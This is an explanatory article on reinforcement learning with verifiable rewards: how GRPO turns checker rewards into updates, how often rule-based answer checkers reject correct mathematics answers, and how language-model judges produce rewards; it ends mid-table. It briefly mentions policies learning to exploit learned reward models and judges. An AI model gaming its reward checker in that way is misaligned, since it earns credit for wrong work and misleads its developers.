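# Language-model judges as reward models in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

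## What does a checker do in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on questions with known correct answers. The model writes a response, and an automatic checker compares its final answer with the correct one. Training then makes responses like those that passed more likely and responses like those that failed less likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics, programming and the sciences, where many answers are either right or wrong.

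Developers apply RLVR late in a language model's training. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then goes through further stages called post-training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides post-training methods into instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, which mostly shapes style; and RLVR, the newest, which improves performance on tasks where a program can check the result.

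The literature calls the model being trained the policy. Each question has a stored correct answer, called the reference answer. The checker, which many papers call the verifier, compares the policy's response with the reference answer and sets a numerical reward. The policy receives only the reward, never the reference answer, so any mistake in the reward directly affects training.

### One training step

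Suppose the question asks for the probability that three tosses of a fair coin give more heads than tails. The reference answer is 1/2. The policy writes eight responses, which differ in their reasoning and sometimes in their final answer because the policy picks each word partly at random. The checker gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Suppose three of the eight match.

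A training algorithm has to turn these eight numbers into a change in the policy's parameters. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek set out in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO does not use the reward directly. It measures each response against the others to the same question:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the response's reward, m is the group's mean reward, s is the group's standard deviation, and A is the response's advantage. With three correct responses out of eight, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, about −0.77. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the policy's expected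 reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves the memory the second network would need.

The update multiplies the advantage by the direction of parameter change that makes the response more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. When the checker evaluates only the end result, every word of a response gets the same advantage. A muddled step in a correct response therefore becomes more likely along with the rest, and the sound lines in a wrong response become less likely.

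GRPO also limits how much one update can change the policy. It divides the probability of each word under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Once this ratio has moved past a set margin, up for a positive advantage or down for a negative one, moving it further does not improve the training objective. A separate penalty grows as the policy moves away from a frozen earlier copy of itself, although Lambert lists several recent reasoning models whose developers have dropped it.

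Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes a large weight and makes the absolute size of the reward irrelevant. If a share p of the group is correct, the formula reduces to √((1 − p)/p) for each correct response and −√(p/(1 − p)) for each wrong one. A single correct response among eight gets about +2.65, twice the figure in the example above, while the seven wrong ones get about −0.38 each. With seven correct and one wrong, the correct responses get about +0.38 each and the wrong one gets about −2.65. A reward of 10 for a correct answer instead of 1 gives the same results, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 10.

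When all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The question then contributes nothing to the update, apart from any drift penalty. Lambert reports that many developers therefore test the questions beforehand and keep only those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

Real runs repeat the step on a large scale. DeepSeek-AI (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, by sampling 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, so there were 512 responses to check before every update. The run lasted 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million responses, some of them tens of thousands of words or word-fragments long. Human markers could not keep up, so the check has to be automatic.

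### Where the reward comes from

Developers used reinforcement learning to train language models before anyone spoke of verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first ChatGPT, people compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the policy then trains against the score. This works for requests that have no correct answer, such as a letter of condolence. However, the reward model doesn't check responses against a known answer. It estimates what people would like, and a policy that trains against its score for long enough may learn to produce responses that score well but aren't good.

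Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in November 2024 in *Tülu 3*, their report on training a family of open models at the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the existing set-up for human feedback but replaced the reward model with a checker, a function that returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts came from school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. They trained with PPO, as RLVR does not require GRPO. They also tried adding a reward model's scores to the checker's reward, and found the results noisier than with the checker alone.

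The idea predates the name, and Lambert, who led the Tülu 3 work, traces it to methods from 2022 and 2023 that used known answers to select or reinforce a model's written reasoning. The first gains under the new name were modest. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The 70-billion-parameter model did not improve on GSM8K, probably because its score was already near the maximum.

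DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and made rule-based rewards the common approach. DeepSeek combined them with GRPO in a much longer run, during which DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, partly because they had seen policies exploit them. The full *DeepSeek-R1* recipe still uses preference-trained reward models to score responses to general requests, and one of these models was trained to judge helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses.

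The reward can also come from a judge, a language model that receives a response and the reference answer, often with the question, and writes a verdict on whether the two agree. The verdict becomes the reward. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call such judges model-based verifiers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, and tested them against rules on mathematics. Like a preference model, a judge is a neural network, so nobody can tell from its code what it will accept. But its task is narrower, because it is given the correct answer and only has to compare the response with it. It does not have to estimate what people would like, or even solve the problem.

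GRPO works with any of these checkers. It needs a number for each response, and changing the checker doesn't affect the rest of the training loop. The version in *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a model trained on labels from a rule that checked answers.

### How a rule compares two answers

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, describes the three steps of a rule-based checker for mathematics as extraction, normalisation and a test of equivalence. For example, a response to the coin question might reason for a page and end with "$0.50$" inside a box, where the dollar signs are typesetting code for mathematics.

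Extraction finds the final answer and discards everything else. DeepSeek's prompts required the policy to put its answer in a specified format, for example a box, so that the program could find it; here it copies out "$0.50$". Lambert and colleagues used a simpler rule for school problems and took the last number in the response. That rule is easy to apply but can pick the wrong number. If the response had ended by noting that 4 of the 8 outcomes favour heads, the program would have extracted 8.

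Normalisation removes differences in notation that don't affect meaning. The program turns "$0.50$" into "0.5" by stripping the dollar signs and the trailing zero. Other rules might delete spaces, drop a thousands separator or convert fractions from one typesetting format to another.

The equivalence test then compares "0.5" with the reference, "1/2". A checker that compares them as strings returns 0 because the strings differ, while one that converts both to numbers returns 1. More elaborate checkers use computer algebra, so that x(x + 1) matches x² + x. Many also allow a small numerical tolerance so that 0.333 matches 1/3, but setting it too wide lets in wrong answers that are close to the reference.

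Some checkers in RLVR don't use a reference answer. For programming tasks, the checker usually runs the policy's code against a set of tests. For instructions such as a word limit, a short function counts the words. Language-model judges are an alternative to rules mainly when the checker must decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

### Two kinds of error

In practice, the reward in RLVR is 1 if the checker finds the answer equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. Papers often write the reward as though this comparison were exact. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for instance, defines it as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. The GRPO formula does not distinguish between actual equivalence and the checker's judgment, and Gupta and Joshi observe that the algorithm amplifies whatever the checker accepts,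 including errors.

A false negative is a correct response that the checker rejects. The string comparison above would have produced one. A false positive is an incorrect response that the checker accepts. "Correct" here refers to the final answer. Under a stricter standard that also required valid reasoning, a correct lucky guess that the checker accepted would count as a false positive. The counts below are for an imaginary checker that has processed 1,000 responses.

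| | Correct responses | Incorrect responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts (reward 1) | 340 | 6 (false positives) | 346 |
| Checker rejects (reward 0) | 60 (false negatives) | 594 | 654 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 340 of 346, or 98.3%. Recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, here 340 of 400, or 85%. This checker's acceptances are nearly always right, but its rejections are much less reliable. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in real rule-based checkers for mathematics.

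Precision depends on the policy as well as on the checker. The checker in the table accepts 1% of incorrect responses and 85% of correct ones. If the questions become harder, so that only 100 responses in 1,000 are correct, then at the same rates the checker accepts 85 correct responses and 9 incorrect ones, and precision falls to about 90%. A precision figure from one set of questions and one policy may therefore not apply to another, and studies that report the two error rates separately are easier to compare.

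### When the answer is a sentence

When answers are short numbers, a developer who finds a false negative can often write another rule to fix it. Correct explanations can be worded in very different ways. If the question is why ice floats on water, the reference answer might be "Ice is less dense than liquid water." One correct response might say that the solid has a lower density than the liquid, and another that water expands as it freezes, so a litre of ice weighs less than a litre of water.

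Extraction still works here if the policy has marked its conclusion, and normalisation can put everything in lower case and remove the full stop. The equivalence test fails because there is no number to compute or expression to simplify, and an exact comparison rejects both responses. If all eight responses in a group are right but none uses the reference answer's wording, the checker gives each a reward of zero, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

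A developer could add the two wordings to a list of accepted answers, but the policy will produce others. The developer could instead accept any sentence that shares enough words with the reference. Then the second response, about litres and weights, would probably still fail, but the false sentence "Liquid water is less dense than ice" would pass with a perfect score because it contains exactly the same words as the reference.

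## Which correct answers do rule-based checkers reject, and how often?

Explanations of why ice floats are an extreme example of correct answers that rule-based checkers reject, but these checkers also reject correct answers in mathematics, sometimes because of a unit or a full stop.

### Why a rule rejects a correct answer

Most of the failures have one of six causes. The examples below for notation, natural language and several sub-answers come from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), and the one for units comes from Huang and colleagues. The last two examples are invented.

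| Cause | Reference answer | Correct answer that a rule may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Units | π/4 | 45° |
| Natural language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Several sub-answers | 16, 3, 1, 1 | w = 16, d = 3, a = 1, b = 1 |
| Failed extraction | 1/2 | "The answer is 1/2", outside the required box |
| Incomplete reference | 3 | −3, when the question asks for a number whose square is 9 |

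Rule-based checkers can reject a correct answer because it is written in a different form from the reference. Huang and colleagues found an example in a question about the diagonals of a polygon with n sides. The reference answer was the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, written as a "C" with n and 4 attached. The rule rejected n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which is equal, because matching the two would require the program to interpret the C as a number of combinations.

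Whether a difference in units makes an answer wrong depends on the question. An angle of 45° equals π/4 radians, and 3 hours equals 180 minutes, but a program that compares only the numbers finds no match. Likewise, "odd" is a complete answer only if the reader knows that the question was about the number of participants. Answers with several parts can also differ in separators, labels and order. A checker may reject "1 and 3" when the reference answer is "1, 3", or reject a correct list of number pairs because the policy wrote the pairs in a different order.

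Some extraction failures are deliberate. If the prompt requires a boxed answer and the policy omits the box, the developer may want the response to fail, but it is still a false negative if the answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method can shift a model's score on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

An incomplete reference can make a checker reject a correct answer even when its equivalence test works. If 3 and −3 are both correct but the reference lists only one, the checker rejects the other. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers collected a model's rejected answers to use as wrong examples in training. Of these, 16.4% were correct, and the checker had rejected them because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence test had failed.

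### How often rules fail in mathematics

To measure recall, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets used for reinforcement learning and collected two responses to each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled all 8,000 responses by comparing the extracted answer with the reference answer. Two people independently labelled 1,000 examples, including 200 from a fifth dataset covering general science. Cohen's kappa for their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

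The researchers ran three open-source checkers on the responses of one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The checker in VERL, a widely used training framework, mainly compares strings. Qwen-Math and Hugging Face's Math-Verify parse the typesetting code and test whether two expressions are mathematically equal. The table gives each checker's recall in per cent.

| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
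|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 86 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 92 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 93 | 47 |

Precision was about 99% or higher on all four mathematics datasets. The average recall of 86% in Huang and colleagues' introduction and the 78% recall on Skywork-OR1 are both for VERL's string comparison, which rejects 14% of correct mathematics responses on average. The two checkers that parse mathematics reject about 7%, or about half as many. Parsing also helps in general science, but even the best of the three checkers rejects 42% of correct responses there.

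These figures leave out rejections caused by incomplete references, because GPT-4o compared each answer with the same reference that the rules used. They probably also leave out most rejections caused by failed extraction, because GPT-4o judged the extracted answer.

Recall also depends on the policy. Huang and colleagues ran Math-Verify on responses from several models and found that its recall averaged 92% for the two that reason at length, well below its recall for the weaker models. They explain that stronger models solve more of the complex questions, whose answers rules handle badly.

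For example, suppose that 80 of 100 questions are easy and have plain numbers as answers, and a checker accepts 99% of the correct responses to them. The other 20 are hard and have long expressions as answers, and the checker accepts 60% of the correct responses to those. A weak policy solves 60 easy questions and 2 hard ones, so the checker's overall recall is (59.4 + 1.2) / 62, or 97.7%. A stronger policy solves 78 easy questions and 16 hard ones, and recall drops to (77.2 + 9.6) / 94, or 92.4%. The checker is the same, but more of its mistakes are now on questions that the weaker policy couldn't solve.

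### How many rejections are mistakes

Xu and colleagues measured how many rejected responses were actually correct. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math collection four times. They kept the roughly 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, re-examined each response, and the researchers counted it as a false negative only if both models found it correct.

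By this count, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were correct. Of the questions with at least one rejected response, 42.1% had a correct response rejected. The researchers checked 200 of the supposed false negatives by hand and disagreed with one. They did not report a similar check of the responses the two models left as wrong, so the true number of false negatives could be higher.

The 38.5% is a share of rejections, although the abstract of *TinyV* describes it as a share of all model-generated responses, which would mean a much higher error rate. Four responses to each of about 250,000 problems make about a million responses, so the checker can have accepted at most about 774,000. Even if all of those were correct, the 87,000 false negatives would be about 10% of all correct responses. By this rough estimate, the checker's recall is at most 90%, which is close to what Huang and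 colleagues measured. The share of rejections that are mistaken is high because the model answered most of the questions correctly, which left few wrong answers to reject.

Xu and colleagues also tracked false negatives while training two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 difficult questions. On average, about 20% of responses were correct but rejected. By the end of training, 46.7% of the questions had produced at least one false negative for one model and 50.5% for the other. These totals are cumulative, so a rise doesn't mean that the checker was getting worse. Selecting questions with low pass rates probably raised the figures, since a question can have a low pass rate either because it is hard or because the checker rejects correct answers.

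False negatives also tend to cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which checker failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight responses to the same question, although question difficulty may explain part of this. An awkward reference answer can make the checker reject every correct response in a group.

### How many questions have answers that rules can check

The datasets in these audits mostly contain questions already selected for reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues point out that developers often leave out questions whose answers are hard to check, so recall can be higher on a curated dataset than on mathematics in general.

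A simple rule can check an answer that is a single numerical term. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), only 60.3% of the exam questions in the mathematics data had such an answer, as did only 45.4% of those in a collection covering at least 48 college subjects.

The mathematics collection has 773,000 Chinese school questions. Its reference answers often include reasoning or cover several sub-questions. In the test set, they average 34 words at elementary level and 54 at high-school level, compared with one word in GSM8K and 1.3 in MATH. A program would have to find the answer inside the reference before making any comparison.

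But rules don't necessarily fail on the other 39.7% of the mathematics questions, because a checker with computer algebra can also handle many answers that are not single numbers, such as formulas, intervals and sets. The college questions were originally multiple-choice, and Su and colleagues removed the wrong options so that the policy had to write out its answer. The share for these questions depends partly on that choice. If the options had been left in, a rule could have checked the chosen letter, although a policy could then have earned some of its rewards by guessing.

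### How much depends on the settings

The case against rule-based checkers also depends on which rules a developer uses. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checker configurations without human or model labels. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers. Many of these preserve the meaning by design, such as adding a space or turning 1/2 into 2/4, so rejecting the result is always a false negative. Others change the meaning, so accepting the result is a false positive. The test produced 307,420 verdicts.

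Two of the configurations used Math-Verify, one with its default setting, which parses answers written in LaTeX, and the other with a setting that parses only plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser derived from the DeepSeekMath code. The fourth tried an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then computer algebra.

Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewriting within its stated scope, and acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. These rates are not all based on the same forms, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. The right-hand column below uses Xin's counts to calculate acceptance for all four configurations on the same 31,266 equivalent rewrites.

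| Configuration | Accepted within its scope | Accepted out of all equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The string normaliser no longer ranks first when the checkers are compared on equal terms, because it rejects every set and every unreduced fraction. The gap between the best and worst configurations remains large, and the two settings of Math-Verify disagree on 49.9% of the rewrites. About 2,000 synthetic reference answers were added because sets and intervals were rare in the real data. Without these synthetic answers, acceptance within scope ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%.

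Many of the failures come from trivial differences in whitespace or punctuation. For example, Math-Verify's LaTeX setting accepts the code for one half but rejects the same code followed by a full stop or a line break. Such differences account for 93.0% of the LaTeX setting's failures within its scope, and 74.1% of the plain-expression setting's. These percentages depend on the make-up of the test, because about half of the equivalent rewrites change only whitespace or punctuation, and a real policy wouldn't produce them in that proportion. But the LaTeX setting rejects 37.2% of these rewrites, which is a poor result because the changes don't affect the mathematical meaning.

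In the real responses that Xu and colleagues collected, the most common cause of false rejections was instead natural language in the response or the reference, ahead of formatting and notation. Xin's test couldn't have found this because it uses short mathematical answers and rewrites them only in ways that are certain to preserve their meaning. The test is better evidence of how a given checker configuration handles a detail such as a full stop than of how often a policy's responses include that detail.

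The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, usually because its parser couldn't read them, and judged all the others correctly. A training program still has to assign a reward when the checker returns no verdict. If that reward is 0, it has the same effect on the policy as a false negative, but the remedy is a better parser rather than a better test of equivalence.

Extraction varied even more. The LaTeX setting accepted 75.1% of boxed answers, the plain-expression setting 8.0%, and the string normaliser none. Xin doesn't count these results as defects, because the normaliser is meant to run after another program has extracted the answer from the box. But a developer who passed boxed answers directly to it would give every correct response a reward of 0.

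### What better rules can repair

Differences in spaces, full stops, line breaks and commands for the same fraction are easy to fix, because the program can remove or standardise them before the comparison in the same way for nearly every question. Intervals, inequalities, roots and logarithms need a proper parser and computer algebra, but general rules can still handle many of them. Developers do make such repairs. For example, Hugging Face introduced Math-Verify after finding that its public ranking of open models had graded mathematics badly, and then re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted, according to its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025).

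Other repairs are risky because the right verdict depends on the question. Xu and colleagues list 1.3% as a correct answer when the reference is 1.27%, and 85.71 when it is 600/7. Both are correct only if the question allows rounding. A checker can ignore order when the answer is a set of solutions, but not when it is the coordinates of a point. Ignoring units lets "18.8" match "18.8°", but it also lets "18.8 metres" match "18.8 kilometres". A program that is given only the two answers must apply the same rule to every question, which produces false negatives if the rule is strict and false positives if it is loose.

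A developer could store the permitted rounding, unit and answer type with each question so that the program can apply the right rule. But someone would have to add this information to every question, and Big-Math alone has more than 250,000.

This kind of repair doesn't work for answers in natural language, because whether "odd" matches "any odd number of participants" depends on the question. This is the main argument for a judge, which can read the question along with both answers. But if the reference is incomplete, a judge that simply compares −3 with 3 will also reject a correct answer. To avoid this, either the judge has to work out the answer itself or somebody has to correct the data.

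In the mathematics sample of Huang and colleagues, Math-Verify still rejects about 7% of the responses that match the reference in meaning, and 12% on Skywork-OR1. In general science, Qwen-Math rejects 42%. These figures are rough upper limits on the share that no rule could accept. In mathematics, for example, a rule that recognises the notation for combinations would accept some of the rejected responses. Rules with good settings are therefore a reasonable choice for much of mathematics, but in general science today's rules reject close to half of the correct responses.

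### Wrong answers that rules accept

False positives are much rarer than false negatives. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers had high precision, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark in which a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives.

The false positives that do occur often come from rules that are too loose. Su and colleagues used a rule that only checked whether the reference appeared in the response. If such a rule compares plain text, a reference of "3" matches a response of "13" or one that gives both 3 and 5 as answers.

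Xin found a less obvious case in the cascade, which accepts a number if its relative difference from the reference is at most 0.0001:

|a − b| / |b| ≤ 0.0001

Here a is the policy's answer and b is the reference. The cascade rejects 101 when the reference is 100, a relative error of 0.01, but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, a relative error of exactly 0.0001. Xin tested 1,287 answers that were wrong by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more.

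The 16% error rate in this test is an average over answers below the threshold, where the rule is perfectly reliable, and answers above it, where the rule is useless. Off-by-one mistakes are also common in counting problems, where the answers can be very large. Comparing whole numbers exactly, with no tolerance, is a simple fix, and the other three configurations rejected all of these wrong answers.

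## How is a language model's verdict turned into a reward?

To grade an explanation of why ice floats, for example, a language-model judge takes a prompt that includes the reference answer and generates a verdict. A short program then converts the verdict into a reward.

### What the judge receives

Su and colleagues' prompt gives their judge the question, the reference answer and the final step of the response. They count every line that isn't blank as a step, so the judge receives only the last such line. The judge must output the single word YES if the answer matches the reference, and NO if it doesn't match or if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The prompt calls for an exact match. If the judge took that literally, it would reject the answer that a litre of ice weighs less than a litre of water when the reference is "Ice is less dense than liquid water." The method therefore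 relies on the judge to look for a match in meaning.

Processing only the last line takes little compute, but that line may not contain the answer. If the policy ends with a remark that ponds therefore freeze from the top, a judge that follows its instructions will reject the response even if its answer is correct. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge the whole response instead. The judge is designed to mark models that reason at length, which often state an answer and then change it. Under its prompt, a later answer counts if it corrects an earlier one, and a response without a clear final answer is incorrect. The drawback is a much longer prompt, since a reasoning model can write thousands of words.

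Huang and colleagues gave their judges the answer that a program had extracted from the response, rather than the full response. This keeps the prompt short, but any extraction mistake is passed on to the judge. They included the question only for judges with special training. They left it out for the others to discourage overthinking, which is long reasoning about a simple comparison. Leaving it out does little harm when the answers are 45° and π/4, because the judge can convert one into the other, but it does more harm with answers such as "odd", whose meaning depends on the question.

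### Why a reference answer makes judging easier

A judge can also mark a response without a reference answer, but Su and colleagues argue that this is as hard as finding the first mistake in a solution. To be sure a page of algebra is right, the judge has to follow every line, and missing one error can lead to the wrong verdict. It could instead solve the problem itself and compare the results, but then it can only mark problems it can solve.

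A judge that has a reference answer can ignore the derivation. The polygon question, for example, asked at how many points the diagonals cross inside the polygon. Solving it requires seeing that every set of four corners produces exactly one crossing, but checking that n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 equals the number of ways to choose 4 items from n requires only the definition of a combination. A small judge can therefore mark answers to problems it couldn't have solved, which is useful when the policy is the stronger model.

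In the 2026 version of their paper, Su and colleagues base their method on this advantage and report that strong language models agree closely with human evaluators when a reference is available. However, the judge then depends on the reference as much as a rule does, so if the reference is wrong, the judge will accept answers that repeat the error.

### From a verdict to a number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model then picks a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one. Suppose the judge gives YES a probability of 0.7 and NO 0.3 for the answer about litres.

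The binary reward of Su and colleagues depends only on the token picked. Their formulas use c for the verdict, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect:

r = 1 if c = 1, and r = 0 otherwise

The program samples the verdict according to the judge's probabilities, so a response with a 0.7 probability of a positive verdict has a 70% chance of a reward of 1 and a 30% chance of a reward of 0. If the program always took the most likely token instead, the reward would be 1 whether that probability was 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99, so it would not reflect how uncertain the verdict was.

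The soft reward uses the probability itself. P(1) and P(0) are the probabilities of the two verdicts:

r = P(1) if c = 1

r = 1 − P(0) if c = 0

r = 0 if the judge outputs anything else

For the answer about litres, the first line gives 0.7 and the second gives 1 − 0.3, which is also 0.7. The reward is the same whichever verdict the program picks, if the two probabilities add up to 1. Usually, a little probability goes to other tokens. If YES has 0.70, NO has 0.25 and other tokens share 0.05, the reward is 0.70 for a YES and 0.75 for a NO. The response would then get a slightly higher reward when the judge rejects it, although the difference is negligible if the judge almost never outputs anything other than YES or NO.

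The binary reward for this response would also average 0.7 over many judgments. But the policy normally gets only one verdict per response, so two identical responses could earn 1 and 0 by chance. The soft reward removes this randomness. The judge may still be too confident or not confident enough, so a reward of 0.7 does not guarantee that 70% of such answers are correct. Su and colleagues suggest that the two rewards differ little in mathematics, where the judge is probably almost certain of most verdicts, and more in subjects with more varied reference answers.

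When the training algorithm rescales soft rewards, it can turn a small difference in the judge's scores into a large difference in advantage. Suppose that all eight responses in a group are correct and the judge accepts every one. With binary rewards, all the advantages are zero. With soft rewards, seven responses might earn 0.99 and the eighth, which is worded unusually, 0.97. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is now very small, so the seven get an advantage of about +0.38 and the eighth gets about −2.65. Binary rewards would produce the same advantages if the judge had rejected the eighth response. The policy becomes less likely to use that wording, although the response's reward was only 0.02 lower.

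Su and colleagues rescaled rewards over a whole batch and did not use GRPO. If the batch also contains responses with rewards near 0, the standard deviation stays large and a reward difference of 0.02 has little effect.

### Judges that reason before the verdict

The judge in these examples is a direct-verdict judge, which writes only a verdict. A reasoning judge writes out an argument first. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reference is π/4 and the policy's answer is 45°. The judge notes that the units differ, multiplies 45 by π/180 to get π/4, concludes that the angles are equal and ends with a boxed 1. A program extracts the boxed number and uses it as the reward, so the set-up still needs an extraction rule, this time for the judge's output. If the judge reaches its length limit before giving a verdict, the program has nothing to extract, and the developer has to decide what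 reward to give.

A judge that writes out its reasoning can work through a conversion in several steps, while a direct-verdict judge must decide in a single token. But reasoning makes a soft reward harder to obtain. Once the judge has written that the angles are equal, it will usually give the verdict 1 a probability close to 1, even if it could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. A developer could have the judge write ten arguments and use the share that end in acceptance as the reward, but this takes about ten times as much compute.

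Papers use the term "generative" for these judges inconsistently. Su and colleagues call their one-word judge generative because a language model generates the verdict as its next token. Huang and colleagues use "generative" for judges that write out their reasoning, and call xVerify discriminative because it gives its verdict directly. Yet xVerify and the judge of Su and colleagues are both language models that continue a prompt with only a verdict. Huang and colleagues are distinguishing judges by whether they reason first, which becomes important when a policy learns to exploit its judge.

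Reasoning may add little when the judge has a reference answer. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, its accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.0% on one test set and fell from 96.2% to 95.9% on another, drawn from datasets outside xVerify's training data. The cost of marking the first set rose from $13.09 to $20.15. GPT-4o is a strong model, and a smaller judge might benefit more from reasoning. Su and colleagues leave open how much reasoning a judge needs when it only compares an answer with a reference.

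### Training a judge

The simplest judge is an ordinary language model with a suitable prompt. Su and colleagues found that training produced better policies with a 72-billion-parameter judge than with a 7-billion-parameter one that had not been trained to judge. But running the larger model on every response takes a lot of compute, so developers train small models specifically to judge.

In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues treated reward modelling as next-token prediction, training the judge to write its verdict as text. Their judge worked without a reference answer. According to Su and colleagues, this approach needs step-by-step explanations, written by people or a model, for training. They also note that the developers of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, trained a judge that used reference answers, but needed about 800,000 examples for mathematics alone.

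Su and colleagues used far fewer examples and no written explanations. They took 20,000 questions from their mathematics collection and 20,000 from their college collection, and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on them with the 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. The policy wrote four responses to each question, so the large judge gave 160,000 verdicts. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce these verdicts, a technique known as distillation. They excluded these 40,000 questions from their later experiments.

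Collecting the examples during reinforcement learning gave the small judge a realistic mix of responses. Their quality varied because the policy was improving throughout, and they included the kind of untidy formatting that the judge would meet in later runs. But the small judge also learns the large judge's mistakes, because the verdicts are not independently checked.

For xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 language models to questions from 24 datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, using different prompts. For the training data, people then checked only the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels disagreed. The researchers also rewrote existing examples to create new ones. For example, GPT-4o produced three to five equivalent forms of a mathematical answer, and other rewrites replaced the letters of multiple-choice options with Roman numerals.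 They used the resulting 43,204 examples to train 14 judges with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

These methods produce direct-verdict judges, but Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning judge. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model judge answers to 1,000 mathematics questions, then discarded duplicates and outputs whose verdicts differed from GPT-4o's. They trained the same model on the roughly 20,000 outputs that remained, partly to shorten its reasoning.

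Developers can also train a reasoning judge by reinforcement learning if they know which verdict is correct. The judge is then the policy, and a simple rule checks its verdict. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train judges that decide which of two responses to the same request is better. They built 22,000 pairs in which one response was worse by design. In the 5,000 mathematics pairs, the worse response did not reach the correct answer. The other 17,000 pairs used requests from real chatbot conversations, and the worse response answered an altered version of the request.

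Whitehouse and colleagues gave the judge a reward of 1 for choosing the better of two responses. Judges that compare pairs often change their verdict when the order of the responses is reversed, so the researchers added a reward that the judge received only if it chose correctly in both orders.

A judge that compares pairs of responses doesn't fit easily into GRPO, which needs a number for every response. Comparing all the pairs in a group of eight takes 28 judgments, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that gives a single response a score from 0 to 10. They had no correct scores to train it on, so they rewarded it when the better response in a pair got the higher score. These judges receive no reference answer, but during training they learned to write their own and compare the responses with it.

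*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) studied which parts of this kind of training are worth the resources they use. Its judges read two to five programs that attempted the same task and picked the only correct one, again without a reference answer. The researchers had already run the programs against tests, so the training labels did not depend on another model's opinion. The judge received a reward of 1 for the right choice, 0 for a wrong choice and −1 for output in the wrong format.

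With the full method, the judge with 14 billion parameters chose correctly 80.5% of the time, averaged over four test sets, and the one with 1.5 billion managed 44.4%. Random guessing would achieve 32.1%. The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Change to the full method | 1.5-billion-parameter judge | 14-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
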